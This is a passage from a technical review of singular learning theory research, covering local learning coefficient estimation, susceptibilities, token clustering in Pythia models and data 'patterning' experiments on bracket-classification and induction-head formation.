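Second, β sets the resolution of the measurement. Both terms of the bound grow with β, so keeping the bound fixed while raising β requires smaller values of A and B. This means moving the cutoff to include smaller modes in the effective distribution. Chen and Murfet conclude that raising β makes the estimate sensitive to finer patterns, such as rarer bigrams, while lowering it limits the estimate to coarse ones.

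This goes further than the theorem. An upper bound shows what an estimate can miss, not what it detects. When the bound grows, a small mode is free to affect the estimate, but it may still have no effect. The useful range of β is also narrow if γ stays fixed. With γ = 300, M = 20 and Q = 10:

| nβ | Bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25A + 10B |
| 10 | 10A + 20B |
| 14 | 98A + 28B |
| 15 or more | None |

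Most of the increase between 10 and 14 comes from the condition on the pull, not from the modes. Doubling both nβ and γ avoids this and doubles the bound to 20A + 40B, but it also keeps the sampler closer to w*.

A direct test would vary β and check whether modes begin to affect the estimate in order of size, but the paper contains no LLC experiment. The nearest later evidence comes from *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026), which varied β in much smaller models (mixture models, reduced-rank regression and small neural networks). As β rose, the samples concentrated on regions where the model used fewer degrees of freedom, and the fluctuations peaked near each transition. This supports the idea that β changes which structure one sees, but it does not connect that structure to modes of text.

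### How accurate are the estimates?

The theorem compares two estimates with each other and does not show whether either is close to the true LLC. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where the true LLC is known. Adaptive samplers such as RMSProp-SGLD, which adjust each weight's step size according to its recent gradients, performed best. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found that RMSProp-SGLD performed better than plain SGLD on a deep linear network.

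The proof covers only plain SGLD. An adaptive sampler rescales the noise as well as the gradient, and two chains with different gradients would rescale it differently. The shared noise would then no longer cancel, so extending the theorem to adaptive samplers, which work best, would need a new argument.

Estimates also depend heavily on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) changed only these settings for one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimated LLC. It recommends keeping the settings constant when comparing estimates and warns that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult. Researchers choose very different values of γ. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), for example, used values between 1 and 5. At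 nβ = 10, a γ of 5 would satisfy the theorem only if M were below 0.5.

Noise in the measured losses can also hide real changes. When Cai applied the variance estimator to small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at the 40th pass through the data. After Cai subtracted this noise, the estimate fell and then rose during training in all five runs, while the raw variance kept falling from the 40th pass to the 100th.

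Chen and Murfet suggest a possible improvement from physics. Physicists who simulate fields on a lattice have long known that Langevin sampling with a finite step size draws from a slightly altered distribution, and they have methods to correct for it. In late 2026, researchers were still choosing the settings largely by eye. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses RMSProp-SGLD, tunes nβ, γ and the step size until a plot of the loss during sampling looks stable at every checkpoint.

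## After the paper: from modes to measurements on language models, 2025 to 2026

On the day Chen and Murfet's paper appeared, Timaeus also released *Structural Inference*, which uses modes to study how the parts of a network respond to changes in its data. Several papers continued this line of research in 2025 and 2026. They use the mode decomposition, but their arguments do not rely on the theorem about LLC estimates.

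### Susceptibility

Suppose one mixes a little computer code into a model's training text. A sampler running on the new mixture would visit slightly different weights near w*. A susceptibility measures how much this changes the average of some chosen quantity φ(w). If h is the fraction of new text, then

χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of the average of φ with h, at h = 0) = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

Here ΔL(w) is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text, and the covariance is taken over weights sampled with the original text. One set of samples is therefore enough to predict the response to any small change in the data.

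*Structural Inference* studies one component of the network, such as an attention head, by defining φ as the rise in loss when only that component's weights move. The average of φ, multiplied by nβ, is the LLC estimate for the component. For a single token y after a context x, the paper uses the loss on that token in place of the loss on the new text.

When a susceptibility is negative, weight changes that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less probable after x. *Structural Inference* calls this effect "expression", because the head seems to help predict y. When the susceptibility is positive, the same changes tend to make y more probable, which the paper calls "suppression".

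These signs are relative to the average token. Suppose a model has a single weight w and two equally common tokens with losses 2w² and 0, so the overall loss is w². Without a pull, the first token's susceptibility is −1/(2(nβ)²) and the second's is +1/(2(nβ)²). The second token therefore counts as suppressed, although the weight does not affect its loss.

The example also shows that a susceptibility is only loosely a rate of change of the LLC. Giving the first token more weight makes the valley steeper but leaves its LLC at 1/2, so the true rate of change is zero. The susceptibility differs from this rate because it keeps φ fixed, while an LLC estimate on the new data would also use the new loss.

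### Modes as hidden factors

An appendix to *Structural Inference* connects these responses to modes. Let X be a table with a row for each change in the data and a column for each head, whose entries are susceptibilities. One can write any change in the data as a combination of mode pairs, each made of a context pattern α and a continuation pattern β. The two patterns may come from different modes. The table then factors as

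X = CP.

The matrix C records how much of each mode pair a data change contains, and P records how strongly each head responds to each pair. C depends only on the data, while P also depends on the network.

Only X can be measured, and many different choices of C and P give the same X. A layer with eight heads yields at most eight independent patterns, far fewer than the number of mode pairs in real text. *Structural Inference* acknowledges that decomposing X can therefore recover only blends of modes. The derivation also assumes that the change in data affects which continuations follow each context but not how often the contexts occur, whereas mixing in code changes both.

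### Recovering the induction circuit

The experiment used a transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads each. The researchers computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then applied principal component analysis (SVD after centring the columns) to each layer separately.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer |
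|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The first component is nearly the same for every head. It separates word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences from spaces and the beginnings of words, which *Structural Inference* interprets as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. The estimator may produce some of this uniformity, because one of its terms multiplies a number for the head by a number for the token. The token's number is the same for every head because it comes from samples in which all the weights move.

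The second component separates the induction circuit from the rest of the network. Earlier experiments had assigned five heads to this circuit: two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one head that attends to the current token. All five had positive values on the component, and the other eleven had negative values. The same split appeared in three more training runs. In the data, the component contrasts repeated sequences with word endings.

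The second component explains little of the total variance, but it accounts for 39% of the variance left unexplained by the first component in layer 1 and 45% in layer 2. The agreement with the earlier classification is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect the heads' different functions, since the calculation did not use that classification. It is weaker evidence about modes, because the researchers compared the component with hand-defined patterns rather than with a decomposition of the text.

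*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked the same measurements through training. It averaged the susceptibilities of all tokens in a category, such as repeated sequences or brackets, and found that these averages began small and grew quickly as the model developed. It also plotted each token as a point, with tokens of similar susceptibilities close together. The cloud of points thickened in one direction as the induction circuit formed, and the second component's share of the variance rose.

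### Why similar tokens should cluster

In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues used modes to explain why tokens form groups in such a cloud. Each sequence xy has a vector of susceptibilities, χ_xy, with one entry per component of the network. They show that

χ_xy = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄.

The number s_αβ(xy) is the weight of x in context pattern α times the weight of y in continuation pattern β. It depends only on the data. The vector χ_αβ is the network's response to that mode pair, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero.

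Gordon and colleagues argue that if y follows x for much the same reasons that y′ follows x′, the two sequences have similar values of s and so should have similar susceptibilities. A strong response to a mode would cluster the sequences that follow it. They compare this to spectroscopy, in which physicists shine light on a material and infer its structure from the frequencies at which it responds.

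The formula is exact, but the argument for clusters needs a further assumption. For any two different sequences, the vectors of s values across all mode pairs are orthogonal, however similar the sequences seem. Each vector has length 1/√q(x), which is 1,000 for a context with a probability of one in a million. Two sequences can be close only if the mode pairs that distinguish them are ignored, which requires the network to respond very weakly to those pairs. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this happens when the model has not learned the distinction. The weak response is close to the insensitivity that Chen and Murfet assumed, and it is still an assumption here.

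Their example of sentence endings, which has one shared mode and one that contrasts capitals with newlines, shows a second difficulty. When a capital and a newline are equally likely after the third context, the values of s are:

| Context and continuation | Shared mode | Contrast mode | Contrast contexts, shared continuations | Shared contexts, contrast continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, capital | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
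| Second, newline | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.71 |
| Third, capital | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The first two sequences have identical values on both modes, so a strong response to the contrast mode would pull them together. But Gordon and colleagues found capitals and newlines after full stops in separate clusters. Only the mixed pairs in the last two columns can separate them. The simple picture of one cluster per mode holds when the matched pairs dominate, which they do not in this example.

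### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 sequences from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and measured the susceptibilities of 32 components of Pythia-14M. They linked each sequence to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many internal links and few links to the rest. They found 510 clusters, averaging 976 sequences each.

Many clusters reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in different clusters from one used for formatting, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Another cluster groups "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers checked them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the sequences.

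To test whether the sampler's results depended on the loss landscape, they repeated the measurement with Gaussian noise around the trained weights. This produced 288 clusters with an average size of 567, and the opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The landscape therefore adds information, although noise alone gave more than half as many clusters as the sampler.

They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a model's internal activity using a few features from a large set. No such features were available for Pythia-14M, so they used features from three layers of Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the final token in at least 80% of the cluster's sampled sequences. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and almost all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of sequences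 from other clusters.

This agreement is weaker than it may appear. The autoencoder features describe the model after it has read y, whereas a susceptibility concerns the model's prediction of y. If a cluster contains only one token, a feature could also match the cluster by detecting that token, without detecting the token's function.

The clusters also remained coherent when the researchers measured the same sequences in larger models, up to 1.4 billion weights. For comparison, they used random sets of sequences, which showed almost no grouping. Sets that share a token but not a function would provide a harder test. Searching for new clusters in the larger models gave fewer:

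| Weights in the Pythia model | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so one would expect more clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to many modes may blur the clusters together.

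None of this work measures a mode. Gordon and colleagues say that the responses χ_αβ are not directly observable, because finding the modes requires the full distribution of text. They therefore hypothesise that clusters correspond to dominant modes. The clusters fit this hypothesis, but they would also fit other accounts in which a network treats similar tokens alike. One could test the hypothesis directly on a small artificial language with a known probability table, by calculating s for every sequence and checking whether it predicts the clusters.

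### Modes and quanta

Michaud and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge called quanta. To find them, they computed the gradient of the loss on individual tokens and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Most of the clusters contained predictions of the same token.

Gordon and colleagues call quanta "a very similar idea" to modes. Both use singular value decomposition, but a mode depends only on the text, while a quantum also depends on the network whose gradients one measures. Quanta are therefore easier to find in practice, but modes can be defined before anyone trains a model.

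Susceptibilities also measure something different from gradients. At a simple quadratic minimum, the samples lie symmetrically around w*, so the curvature of a token's loss determines its susceptibility and the slope contributes nothing. Gordon and colleagues note that the two kinds of clustering would be formally related if the loss landscape had no flat directions, but the loss landscapes of neural networks do have them.

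### Choosing data to shape a network

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, now with a row for each structure and a column for each piece of data, a small change dh in the data changes the measured structure by dμ = χ dh. To produce a desired change, they use

dh = χ† dμ,

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data. A structure that responds weakly to the data needs a correspondingly larger change.

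They tested this on transformers that learn to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data leaves out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A model can then fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted strings show which rule a model has learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

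Wang and Murfet looked for training strings whose susceptibilities differed most between the two kinds of model. Some were almost nested, with an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Others had almost equal numbers of brackets. They generated more strings of each type and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
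| With more almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

As predicted, the almost-nested strings pushed every model towards counting, and the almost-equal strings made nesting more common. Neither addition contained any of the omitted strings. The effect was substantial, but the experiment did not compare these additions with similar strings chosen without using susceptibilities.

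The LLC estimates support only half of the explanation. Wang and Murfet expected each addition to raise the LLC of the rule they wanted to discourage, since Bayesian learning prefers the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal. The almost-nested strings did this. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a linear approximation. Another possible reason, illustrated by the one-weight example, is that a susceptibility need not show which way the LLC moves.

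In a second experiment, they used the component associated with induction to choose tokens, then changed how much those tokens counted in training the 3-million-weight language model. Giving the most strongly associated tokens a weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them a weight of four made the heads form earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

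These results do not use Chen and Murfet's modes. *Patterning* uses the word "mode", but for the singular vectors of the susceptibility table, which depend on the trained network and the chosen data. It does not cite the 2025 paper.

### Larger models and known mechanisms

By late 2026, researchers were applying these measurements beyond small language models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses the loss on a whole dataset as φ instead of the loss of one component. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) estimates susceptibilities for models whose parameters encode a program. When the program solves the task exactly, the loss is zero, so the parameters are at a true minimum and the missing-minimum problem does not arise.

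The main difficulty for large language models was that nobody had compared the estimates with a mechanism established by other means. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made this comparison in Pythia-1B on the task of predicting the right closing bracket. Using only interventions on the network's internal activity, they identified 26 components that carry out the task. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that write it reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size had little effect.

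They then measured the loss landscape around all 144 components at 154 points in training. They used the divergence from the model's own predictions as the loss, so every checkpoint was an exact minimum. Standard SGLD settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. With a pull toward the checkpoint's weights strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull. They therefore restricted sampling to a region where the predictions barely changed.

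At the final checkpoint, removing components with higher LLC estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Ji and colleagues also found that, between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's average curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it, after controlling for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

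Most of that second agreement is not specific to the component. Replacing a component's own removal effect with the median across the model gave a correlation almost as high, at 0.50. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for such text. The results cover one model and one artificial task.

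Inside the region Ji and colleagues sampled, curvature accounted for nearly all of the LLC estimate. At a moderately high inverse temperature, the next correction was typically 0.032% of the estimate, so the special geometry that distinguishes singular learning theory from ordinary curvature measurements added very little there. The curvature part kept growing as they raised the inverse temperature, because there was no clear gap between steep and flat directions, so no single inverse temperature gave a natural value for the LLC. This growth fits Chen and Murfet's view that inverse temperature sets a resolution, but Ji and colleagues did not relate the newly counted directions to modes.

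Cost is also a constraint. *Structural Inference* reports that measuring every attention head at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Using these measurements to control training would require measuring many checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a procedure in which developers monitor a model during training, change the data when a measurement leaves an agreed range, and check the result. It found no published system that does all of this at scale. Wang and Murfet changed the data once, before training began, and left changing it during training to future work.
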